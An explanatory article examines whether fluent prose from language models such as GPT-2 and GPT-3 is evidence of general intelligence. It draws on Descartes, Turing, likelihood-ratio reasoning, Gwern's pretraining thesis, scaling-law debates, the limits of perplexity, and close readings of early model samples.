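# Whether fluency in language style indicates general intelligence in language models

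## What the inference from style to intelligence says

The question of whether a computer program that writes well must also be intelligent became practical in February 2019, when the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A user typed an opening, and GPT-2 continued it, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI called the program "chameleon-like" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) because its output matched both the style and the subject of the opening.

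The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reprinted several GPT-2 samples that month in Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*. Given a homework question about the causes of the American Civil War, GPT-2 wrote something very like a padded student essay, including false starts ("So let's try again"). One reader commented that the program seemed to have learned from high school students trying to reach a word count. Given a sentence about Legolas and Gimli, two characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, it wrote a battle scene in which Aragorn and Gandalf appear and the victors make speeches about remembrance. Asked to describe itself, it wrote a paragraph fit for a research group's press release, including a hope for "future collaborations". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such systems, acknowledged the program's "stunningly fluent sentences"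 in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020).

OpenAI picked its published samples by hand. It reported that GPT-2 gave a reasonable result about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. Readers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Alexander noticed many of them but still concluded that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world". On that view, a program that can write in every style must have learned a lot about the things people write about, and may have made some progress toward general intelligence. The opposing view is that style is a narrow skill that a program can learn from patterns in words.

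### How a language model learns to write

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Developers train the network on text instead of programming it with rules of grammar. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of eight million web pages.

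Researchers track progress by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They often give it in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. On enwik8, a standard sample of Wikipedia, OpenAI reported 0.93 bits per character for GPT-2, down from the previous record of 0.99.

A language model uses the same next-token prediction to write. The network predicts which tokens are likely to come next, the program samples one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text, and the network predicts again from the longer text. No step checks the result against the facts.

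A model with only this training, such as GPT-2, is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers can fine-tune a base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For example, OpenAI suggested fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that a user could request a review with a given star rating and product category. A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer users helpfully in a set manner. Part of that training often uses people's judgments of the model's answers to make the kind they prefer more probable.

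The extra training also affects a model's prose. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) includes several models' continuations of "The meaning of life is". GPT-2's ended with "people are just machines", while the chat model GPT-4 gave a balanced survey of personal values, relationships and self-discovery. The difference partly reflects GPT-4's greater ability, but one would also expect an even-handed tone from a model trained to be an assistant. A chat model's usual prose is therefore a poor guide to the range of styles it could produce.

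### Style, fluency and general intelligence

Style here means how a text is written, as distinct from its content: word choice, rhythm, tone, genre, and the habits that mark an author. Fluency means producing well-formed text that reads naturally and fits its genre, whether or not the content is true or makes sense. For example, in a battle scene GPT-2 wrote, Gimli "had been in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it". The sentence contradicts itself, but it is fluent and suits a fantasy novel.

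General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. It comes in degrees, and the definition does not require consciousness. In their technical paper on GPT-2, Alec Radford and his co-authors at OpenAI described the AI systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and said they wanted to move towards generalists. A program that only plays chess is a narrow expert, however well it plays. The dispute about style is over whether a program that writes well in any style is also a narrow expert, skilled only at prose.

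Mahowald and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of language ability. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right, including its grammar and idiom. Functional competence is using language to achieve something, which also takes reasoning, world knowledge and an understanding of other people. They consider it a fallacy to assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, or to conclude from a model's poor reasoning that it is a bad model of language.

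### Descartes and Turing

The idea that apt language reveals a mind is much older than computers. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines built to look and act like people, and proposed two tests to tell them apart from people. The first was language. A machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain place, but it could never arrange words variously enough to reply fittingly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Magpies and parrots, he noted, also utter words without showing that they understand them. The second test was action. Descartes called reason "an universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does, and so would sooner or later fail at something. A clock, for example, keeps time better than any person but has no mind. His argument is an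 early version of the contrast between narrow skill and general intelligence.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a conversational test for machines. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, on almost any subject, and tries to tell which is which. Turing's sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet, which the witness declines. Later, he imagines an interrogator questioning a machine about a sonnet it has written. Asked why it Chose "a summer's day" over "a spring day", the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing noted that examiners use this kind of questioning to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He considered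 success in the game sufficient grounds for crediting a machine with thought, but accepted that a machine might think and still fail. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, used Turing's private papers to argue that he probably knew of Descartes's language test, and that both men meant their tests as near-certain evidence of something inside the speaker, rather than as definitions of thinking.

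### Three versions of the inference

Both men emphasised fitting replies to unexpected questions, not style alone. Turing's interrogator could ask why a word was there, but nobody questions GPT-2 while it produces a sample. A reader who infers intelligence from style alone is relying on much less evidence, so that inference needs its own defence. People make the inference in three versions, which require different evidence.

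On the strongest version of the inference, mastering style requires general intelligence. Some abilities can't be faked at length. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber gives the example of Pietro, who chats for an hour in perfect Italian. It would be silly to say that he is only faking fluency, because being able to speak like that is what fluency means. By the same reasoning, nobody can fake good style over a long text. But the strongest version also needs a step from having the style to being able to reason about unfamiliar problems, and the Pietro example doesn't support that step.

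A single counterexample would refute the claim of necessity. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one, a creature called Blockhead that behaves just like a person by looking up a stored response to every possible input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites an estimate that a table covering just 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. So Blockhead shows at most that convincing language without intelligence is logically possible. Whether a machine that can actually be built could produce such language without intelligence is an empirical question. The answer also depends on what counts as mastery. If mastery includes keeping a plot consistent through a long novel, the claim of necessity becomes more plausible, but only because the test now covers memory and planning as well as style.

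A weaker claim is that mastery of style *usually accompanies* general intelligence. This claim depends on how often the two occur together, and among whom, so one or two counterexamples don't refute it. Mahowald and colleagues point out that people build everyday sentences from what they know, what they can work out and what they want, so listeners reasonably treat sentences as evidence of what is in the speaker's mind. That habit comes from experience with humans, and it misled people as early as the 1960s, when users credited the very simple chatbot Eliza with intelligence. In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* (2023), the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it had misled people again with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had the language skill that people once expected only from a system as intelligent as a person, but in his view this skill had turned out not to be "the crystalline indication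 of intelligence" that Turing was after.

The remaining version is that *improvement* in style predicts general intelligence later on, perhaps in a successor to the improving system. This can be true even if today's fluent system understands very little. Alexander argued along these lines in a post read aloud on the SSC Podcast (2019), answering a machine learning researcher who had called GPT-2 a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher". He described a series of increasingly careful plagiarists. The first copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, the next swaps a few words, and the next restructures the sentence. The most careful keeps only the idea, which he understands well enough to express any way he likes, and nobody calls that plagiarism. In Alexander's view, GPT-2 was doing what people do, only more coarsely. If so, getting better at imitation is progress toward understanding.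 The weak point is the assumption that style and reasoning improve together. A program might keep improving as a stylist without reasoning any better, or another kind of training might greatly improve its reasoning but not its prose. Only a record of several models over time can settle whether the two improve together, since a single impressive sample has almost no bearing on it.

The disagreement has continued for years after GPT-2. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes three groups. The first believes that language models have passed Turing's test and are therefore showing signs of intelligence. The second believes that they have passed but are not intelligent, and so rejects the inference. The third denies that they have passed, but may still accept the inference.

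### How much a good page of prose should change one's mind

The claim that style usually accompanies intelligence is a claim about strength of evidence, and there is a standard way to measure that. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way. To update a belief, one states it as odds and multiplies:

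odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Start with a 20% chance that a writer is generally intelligent, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose first that the writer is a person, and that people write in good style with probability 0.9 if they are generally intelligent and 0.05 if they are not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, so a page of good prose raises the odds to 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, which is a chance of about 82%. Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 such people, 200 are generally intelligent, and 180 of those write well. Of the other 800, 40 write well. So 180 of the 220 people who write well are generally intelligent.

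A language model may well write in good style whether or not it can reason, because it is trained to match vast amounts of text and has had far more practice at this than any person. If the probability of good style is 0.95 for a model that can reason and 0.8 for one that can't, the ratio falls to about 1.19, and the same page of good prose raises the estimate from 20% to only about 23%.

| Writer | Observation | Probability if generally intelligent | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards (from 20%) |
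|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Good style | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | about 82% |
| Trained system | Good style | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | about 23% |
| Trained system | Bad style | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | about 6% |

Fluent writing can therefore be strong evidence of general intelligence in people but weak evidence of it in models. A reader who applies the human likelihood ratio to a model will be badly overconfident, even though that ratio was right for every writer they had met before. Reading more samples does not help much, since a system that can write one good page without general intelligence can probably write a hundred.

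The last row of the table shows that if the trained system writes badly, the odds that it is generally intelligent fall to a quarter of what they were, and the probability falls to about 6%. Bad style is therefore more informative than good style, and also rarer. With these numbers the system writes well 83% of the time, so good style is expected and cannot change the belief very much.

The two camps disagree mainly about the 0.8, the probability that a system without general intelligence would write well anyway. Someone who believes that style requires general intelligence is in effect setting it to zero, so that one well-written page would prove general intelligence. Setting it to 0.3 gives a final estimate of about 44%. The forecast needs a different pair of probabilities: how likely the observed improvement in style would be if a generally intelligent successor were coming, and how likely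 it would be if none were. If companies would have produced models with better style in either case by adding text and computing power, the ratio of these two probabilities is also close to 1.

Bad prose also needs some care as evidence, because developers train chat models to write in a set manner, which can make even a generally intelligent system write badly. Suppose this training raises the chance that such a system writes badly from 5% to 15%, while the chance for a system without general intelligence stays at 20%. The likelihood ratio for bad style is then 0.75, and seeing bad style lowers the estimated probability of general intelligence from 20% to about 16%, rather than to 6%.

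## The theoretical argument that predicting text requires understanding

The best-known reason to think that a model without general intelligence is unlikely to write well comes from how developers train language models. A language model improves by predicting text more accurately, and what people write depends on what they know and how they think. To predict the last chapter of a detective story, for example, a reader has to work out who did it. So a model that keeps getting better at prediction should eventually have to learn to reason, once it has learned everything easier. The writer Gwern Branwen called this argument the pretraining thesis and set it out in detail in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2.

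### From random characters to readable prose

Gwern describes what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. If a model gives probability p to the character that actually comes next, its loss on that character is log2(1/p) bits, and its overall loss is the average across characters. An untrained model gives equal probability to all 256 values of a byte (the unit in which computers store a simple character), so its loss starts at log2(256) = 8 bits per character.

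The model improves quickly at first. It learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears every five characters or so, which reduces its loss to about 5 bits, although its output is still gibberish. Next it learns which strings of letters are words, so it can often complete a word from the first half. It also learns punctuation, plurals and possessives. The loss is now 3 to 4 bits, and the words in its output are spelled correctly but make no sense together.

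After that, the model has little left to learn within words and starts to learn which words go together. Nautical terms, for example, cluster in sea stories. If "Jefferson" has just appeared, "Washington" may soon follow, so the model gives "W" some probability, and once "W" appears, it gives "ashington" a high probability. This takes the loss below 3 bits. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense, though the model may still write that Washington was President after Jefferson. Between 1 and 2 bits, it imitates genres, and its samples sound human for a few sentences. Longer samples still contain errors, such as when someone who was alive turns out to be dead ten sentences later, or an essay drifts into an irrelevant argument.

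Gwern puts human performance at predicting text at about 0.7 bits. He thinks the gap between a fluent model and a person comes from everything the model still gets wrong, such as cause and effect, logic, and the motives of a dozen people scheming at a dinner. A model that closed the gap could do any writing job a person can, and he asks how anyone could then deny that it understands.

The numbers in this account are rough illustrations, which Gwern says he based on watching small models learn to predict text one character at a time. The human figure is especially uncertain. Gwern quotes an estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who asked people to guess the next character of English texts. If the true figure is near the top of that range, a model could predict text as well as people do while still at the stage where only its short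 samples sound human.

### Why errors of sense barely change the loss

To show how little the loss reflects understanding, Gwern uses the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader would notice if "she" became "he". But a model that picks between the two pronouns at random has a loss of only 1 bit on that word, while a model that has learned that Janelle is a woman's name has almost none. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, which Gwern gives as under 0.02.

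A single error raises the average loss even less in a longer text. Suppose somebody dies early in a novel of 500,000 letters and spaces. Much later, the model fails to account for the death and gives the right word a probability of 1/32. This mistake would ruin the scene for a reader, but it adds 5 bits to the total loss, or 0.00001 bits per character. By comparison, learning how common each letter is reduced the loss by about 3 bits per character.

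Gwern writes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the smallest remaining improvements in loss require the most intelligence. He compares them to rare decisions in a person's life. Most of what anyone does is routine, such as picking up a mug or walking downstairs, and nearly everyone can do it. People differ in how they handle rare choices, and one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison while barely changing an average over all their actions.

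Training might never reach these last improvements, since a network could go on memorising instead, but Gwern argues that memorising eventually stops helping. A network could store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method for addition would take up, so memorising is easier at first. But the internet contains far more sums than the network can store, so the most compact way to predict them all is eventually to do the arithmetic.

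If this account is right, a model learns style before it learns to reason. It can imitate a genre at a loss of 1 to 2 bits, while reliable reasoning comes later. Every model trained this way therefore goes through a period in which it writes well and reasons badly. Fluency shows that a model has reached this stage, but not whether it has gone further, which is a reason to keep the 0.8 high in the earlier example of updating on a page of good prose. The account gives more support to the forecast, since a fluent model has at least completed the early stages of a process that might lead to intelligence.

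Models also learn some aspects of good writing late. One of Gwern's examples of a deep error is a word that doesn't help build towards an essay's conclusion. So a model learns early to write a page in the right genre, but may learn only later to construct a long argument well.

### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argued after the release of GPT-4 that a model trained on human writing isn't limited to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as 15,347, 103, 149. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. But a model processes text from left to right, so it gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes have several hundred digits each,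 an ordinary computer can easily write the list, but no known method could predict the factors in a reasonable time.

Yudkowsky thinks much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and write down the result, but a model has to predict the result from the description of the method. A writer may spend a day on a paragraph that the model has to predict as it goes along. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make next takes a detailed understanding of that person.

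This shows that predicting text can require more than human intelligence, but not how intelligent any real model becomes. One reply to Yudkowsky imagined a version of rock paper scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a player can ignore the message and still win a third of the games without learning anything about codebreaking. Another reply was that models may get much of their ability by copying the steps that people write down when they reason. Imitation would then be one of the ways a model learns to think, at least until it becomes much better than people at prediction.

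Yudkowsky's argument is about predicting the text that somebody actually wrote, but a reader who judges a model by its prose sees only that it can write something plausible, which is easier. For example, a model that can't factor large numbers could still write a list of products and factors in the right format, and it would look fine to anyone who didn't check the multiplication.

### From lower loss to greater intelligence

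Gwern called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. Theorists know of several algorithms that can solve any problem in principle but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might likewise take more text than exists, far larger models, or a different kind of network. Training might also keep improving a model's command of facts and surface patterns without ever teaching it to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples, even though OpenAI had only trained it to predict text.

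The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' case into four claims:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss just by adding computing power and data.
2. The loss might fall all the way to the minimum that the randomness of text allows.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. It could write a textbook on advanced geometry, or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
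4. Models become more intelligent fast enough, as the loss falls, for achievable improvements to matter.

Good evidence supported the claim that loss will keep falling. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss follows a power law in computing power. Their exponent of 0.050 means that each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported that the trend continued over a further hundredfold increase in computing power with only small deviations.

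Nostalgebraist accepted the first three claims and rejected the fourth. The trend matters a great deal if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the computing power, but not at all if it takes 10^100 times as much. The abilities people care about might also depend on the last reductions in loss, which are too small to distinguish from noise in the test data. Gwern's point about the last bits then counts against his own argument, because the lower the loss has to fall before those abilities appear, the longer a model can keep improving without gaining them.

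Nostalgebraist thought the enthusiasts had poor evidence for their premise that GPT-3 was clearly more intelligent than GPT-2. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. But OpenAI had tested GPT-3 mainly by putting examples of a task in its input, so its scores depended on whether it could tell what the tester wanted as well as whether it could do the task. BERT-Large had also usually been fine-tuned on more examples than GPT-3 saw. Nostalgebraist published the post as an unfinished draft and said he no longer stood by all of it. He forecast that little would come of language models' abstract reasoning, and later models proved him wrong. However, developers had by then trained them directly on reasoning problems, so their success doesn't show that lower loss would have been enough.

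A researcher who writes as janus replied to nostalgebraist, defending the fourth claim on the grounds that small errors compound. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. A small improvement in prediction can therefore make a useless system reliable. Nostalgebraist answered that writing also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly. He suggested this is because even small models nearly always choose an acceptable word, and an odd word doesn't usually ruin a text right away.

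That exchange suggests that style would also come before reasoning because a few odd words do less harm to a story than one wrong step can do to a proof. A model with a moderate error rate could therefore write good stories but fail at nearly every long calculation. Janus agreed that models learn to write like famous authors before they learn that objects still exist when nobody mentions them. Children learn these things in the opposite order. But Janus thought it was wrong to conclude that models learn only shallow patterns, since they might reach the same understanding by a different route, and GPT-3 already had much less trouble with object permanence than GPT-2.

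### How much GPT-3 improved on GPT-2

The fourth claim is about how much intelligence a given drop in loss brings, so the size of the drop matters. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but these figures appear to be in different units. He got 3.3 from GPT-2's perplexity of 10. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32, so this figure is in bits per token. He got 1.73 from OpenAI's scaling formula, which extends work by Kaplan and colleagues. They measure loss in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 1.73 nats is about 2.50 bits.

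*The Pile* is a large collection of texts, including books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The paper that introduced it, *The Pile* (2021), tested both models on the same texts and reported the results in bits per byte, which for ordinary English is nearly the same as bits per character.

| Comparison | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern's figures, in mixed units | 3.3 | 1.73 | about 48% |
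| The same figures in bits per token | 3.32 | 2.50 | about 25% |
| *The Pile*, in bits per byte | 1.05 | 0.72 | about 31% |

GPT-3's loss was therefore a quarter to a third lower than GPT-2's. The correction somewhat helps Gwern's argument, because if GPT-3 was much more intelligent, a smaller drop in loss was enough to make it so. But Gwern admitted that he had no idea what abilities a further drop of about 30% would bring, and that he knew of nobody who did. A single comparison between two models isn't enough to establish how loss translates into intelligence.

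GPT-3's results also suggest that reaching Gwern's human benchmark of about 0.7 bits per byte doesn't mean understanding everything. GPT-3 nearly matched it in 2020, with 0.72, and did better on some kinds of text, with 0.62 on abstracts of medical papers. But it still fell short of people on Winogrande, a harder version of the pronoun problem in which the reader has to work out from the sense of a sentence which noun is being referred to. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 got 77.7% right even with examples to follow, while people get 94.0%.

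Part of the explanation may be that the human figure comes from different texts. Gwern guessed in a footnote that GPT-3 still had about twice a person's error, and said the comparison was hard to make. A model can also match people's average error while making more mistakes about meaning, because it has read far more than anyone and can predict names, quotations and stock phrases that no human would guess. Human-level prediction error is therefore weak evidence of human-level understanding.

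### Perfect and imperfect prediction

The pretraining thesis is much more secure for a perfect predictor than for a merely good one. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out, the lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy of the text, the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Call the difference between a model's loss and this minimum its excess loss. The total excess is a weighted average of the excess on each kind of passage, and on no kind can it be less than zero. So if one kind of passage makes up a fraction f of all text, then

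excess loss on those passages ≤ total excess loss / f

A perfect predictor has zero total excess error, so it has zero excess error on every kind of passage, however rare. It can't have a hidden weakness in logic or medicine if the text covers those subjects at all. This is the sound part of the thesis, but it doesn't apply to problems unlike any in the text. A perfect predictor would also reproduce people's errors, because the best prediction of a weak student's exam paper includes the wrong answers.

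For an imperfect predictor, the guarantee is very weak. Suppose a model is only 0.01 bits per character above the minimum, and reasoning matters for one character in a thousand. The excess on those characters could be up to 0.01 / 0.001 = 10 bits, in which case the model would give the correct character about a thousandth of the probability it should. Such a model could be nearly perfect on average but fail badly wherever reasoning matters. For comparison with the 0.01-bit gap, GPT-2 beat the previous record on the Wikipedia sample enwik8 by 0.06 bits.

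### Average loss as a guide to ability

The formula shows only what could happen, but in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that a similar failure must happen in a simple case, where a common kind of language model copies a string of 0s and 1s. If the model copies some string correctly and with near certainty at every length, there must be other, similar strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. They tested this on a small model they had trained and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a string of 0s and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the chance of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed, while the average losses on the two strings moved closer together. The single error was averaged over all the correct 0s, much as Janelle's pronoun is averaged over 73 characters.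 Copying long strings of digits is an artificial task, so the proof doesn't show how often average loss misleads in practice.

Veličković and colleagues also showed that the less accurate of two models can have the lower loss, because loss measures confidence as well as correctness. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 70% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 60%. The other is right 80% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. The more accurate model has the higher loss, about 1.34 bits per question against 0.91, because each confident mistake adds a lot to its loss.

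*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well average loss predicts a model's accuracy on 66 tasks, using records of how models improved during training. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy, was off by an average of 3.56 percentage points even when given the true future loss. A small neural network given the model's past accuracy and its loss on each token was off by 1.99 points. About 90% of the improvement came from switching to a network that used past accuracy, and the rest came from the token losses. Giving the network the average loss instead of the token losses brought no benefit over past accuracy alone.

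Average loss did carry some information in that study, since the S-shaped curves predicted scores better than guessing each task's usual score. But it added nothing once a model's earlier performance on the task was known. The study used only classification tasks, mostly with small models, and according to the paper, results might differ on tasks in which a model has to write.

Average loss doesn't reliably measure good writing either. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used one language model to measure how predictable texts written by others were. Among the examples it discusses, a repetitive text and one with very simple words and sentences scored best, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound scored worst. Original phrases are hard to predict, so this kind of score penalises originality, which readers often value.

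Model compression, which simplifies a trained model to make it cheaper to run, provides the clearest case of average loss hiding a failure of reasoning. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared several compression methods on financial tasks. Ranking the compressed models by perplexity on Wikipedia text gave the right order for classifying documents but the wrong order for answering questions about numbers. A method called Wanda preserved much of the ability to classify but largely destroyed the ability to answer numerical questions. Because perplexity is a single average, a developer who checked only how well the model predicted ordinary prose would not have known which ability was lost.

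## What close readers of early models concluded

Gwern's account of falling loss implies that a model will write well for some time before it reasons well. Most people who closely studied the output of early models between 2017 and 2020 found something like this, though they disagreed about what it meant. They were skilled readers, but they worked from samples that they or someone else had chosen, and they had no control group.

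One good imitation of a novelist shows that a model can produce one, but not how often it does, because people rarely publish the failures. In December 2019, The Economist published an interview with GPT-2. Marcus pointed out in The Gradient that for every answer the magazine printed, it had left out four that were less coherent or less funny. If GPT-2 gave a coherent answer only 30% of the time, the chance of at least one coherent answer in five tries would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, so the printed interview would look mostly coherent even though most of the model's answers weren't.

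### Babbling

Two years before GPT-2, the economist Robin Hanson argued that much human talk takes little understanding. In *Better Babblers* (2017), he describes knowing how to write as knowing which words go together. A writer picks a first word, then a second that goes well with it, then a third that fits both. Correlations among a few words are low-order, and those among many are high-order. The same idea applies to which kinds of sentences or chapters should follow one another.

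A computer can learn the lowest-order correlations between words by counting, but counting soon stops working as the order rises. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, while the 40 gigabytes of text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 contain only about 7 billion words. Machine learning can estimate correlations of somewhat higher order from the same text. Hanson thought that low-order correlations, including these, can't capture knowledge that has a "deep" structure.

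Hanson had graded student essays for 18 years, and he thought the median student learned mostly low-order correlations about which words to use, which go together, and which sound good. When the correct answer to an exam question differed from the one these correlations suggested, most students got it wrong. To take an example that isn't Hanson's, someone who has learned only that heavy things fall hard will say that a hammer dropped on the Moon lands before a feather. They land together because there is no air to slow the feather.

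He saw the same thing in polite conversation, inspirational TED talks, and pundits' discussions of quantum mechanics, and called it "babbling". Babbling has meaning and can comfort or entertain, but an audience that doesn't know the subject may mistake it for deep understanding.

Hanson gave only his impressions and did not measure how much people babble. His exam question is more useful, because it distinguishes students who understand the subject from those who have only picked up its vocabulary, even when both write equally good essays.

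Alexander stressed in Slate Star Codex that GPT-2 guesses each word from the whole essay so far, not just the last word or the last ten, so it isn't a babbler in the most literal sense. Hanson's argument depends on whether correlations across longer stretches of text amount to a grasp of the subject.

### Skimming and reading closely

The writer Sarah Constantin applied Hanson's idea to GPT-2 in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). When she skimmed OpenAI's published samples for their style and key words, they all seemed normal. One read like a science press release and another like a celebrity gossip site. But when she concentrated, she found they often didn't make sense.

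In one GPT-2 sample about scientists who discover a population of unicorns, a scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their "distinctive horn", and the next sentence calls them "four-horned". Constantin noticed that Ovid was a Roman poet whose name has nothing to do with horns, and that the animals can't have both one horn and four. Yet each phrase suits a report about a new species, since scientists do name species after famous people or striking features.

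Another of her examples comes from the end of the battle scene with Legolas and Gimli, where "the morning mist cleared, and the day turned to dusk". Both events are common in fantasy novels, so each half of the sentence is plausible. Only a reader keeping track of the time will notice that the sentence jumps from morning to evening.

Some of Constantin's acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong with the GPT-2 samples even when they tried. Constantin herself found a sample about Spanish history obviously absurd, but she lost focus while reading one about video games, which don't interest her, and it seemed fine. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot".

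That comparison is suggestive, but the video game sample may have been better. A proper experiment would give two groups the same samples and tell one group to skim. Fooling inattentive readers is also much easier than passing Turing's own test, in which the interrogator is suspicious and can ask questions.

### Judging intelligence from conversation

Constantin also said that she couldn't tell from casual conversation how intelligent a person was, in the sense that IQ tests measure. The job applicants she interviewed all seemed bright, but the vast majority couldn't solve a simple maths problem, and those who could hadn't seemed any brighter. She had taught schoolteachers who were very bad at mathematical reasoning but witty and engaging after hours. Blogs by intellectually disabled people seemed to her as funny and creative as anyone else's.

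If Constantin is right, the earlier example of updating on a page of good prose used too high a likelihood ratio even for human writers, because it assumed that only 5% of people without general intelligence write in good style. But a maths problem tests a narrow skill, and one commenter objected that most people use mathematical reasoning only in maths settings. Constantin replied that she meant basic arithmetic and following a chain of argument, which she considered central to what distinguishes people from other mammals. Her applicants were also an unusual group, since employers usually interview people who already look capable on paper. That leaves less variation for an interviewer to detect.

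Several commenters said they could judge intelligence from conversation. One found her claim shocking and compared the ability to noticing who is tall. This commenter changed schools several times as a child and remembered forming impressions of new classmates within a day or so. Those impressions matched the results years later, when schools sorted pupils with what amounted to an IQ test. The commenter admitted that this memory might be selective.

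Constantin accepted that her experience might be less universal than she had assumed. She suggested that some people ask probing questions, while she keeps to comfortable subjects that everyone knows about, such as family. Both sides could then be right, because the commenters would be judging how people deal with a difficult question, much as Turing's interrogator does, while she was judging their manner. Style alone would then be fairly weak evidence of intelligence, even in people.

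### "Run without being able to walk"

The blogger nostalgebraist, whose later doubts about scaling appear above, was much more impressed by GPT-2's prose. In 2019 he complained that scholars of language were ignoring a remarkable discovery. As a teenager in the early 2000s, he had read books by Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker, when researchers struggled to build a neural network that could even form the English past tense. A child who has learned to add "-ed" may say "eated", but the networks produced blends such as "ated", which children don't typically say.

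GPT-2, by contrast, made its verbs agree with their subjects, inflected irregular words correctly, and joined many clauses correctly in long sentences. It also reproduced the rhythms of many kinds of prose, good and bad. Nostalgebraist thought people who only typed an opening and read the continuation were missing its best work. He preferred to fine-tune it on one author and let it write freely. He started fine-tuning it on some of Vladimir Nabokov's books before leaving for work, and when he came home it was writing passages he thought would have been good coming from Nabokov himself. He also fine-tuned it on a well-known blogger's posts, and later on his own writing, a style he could claim to be an expert on, and found the results uncanny.

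These imitations count against Hanson's suggestion that people might set themselves apart from machines by developing very distinctive ways of talking. GPT-2 could learn a distinctive style from about a dozen books in six hours. However, nostalgebraist knew which passages came from the machine, and he picked the best of the blogger imitations to publish. His report is strong evidence that GPT-2 could write this well, but it gives little indication of how often it did.

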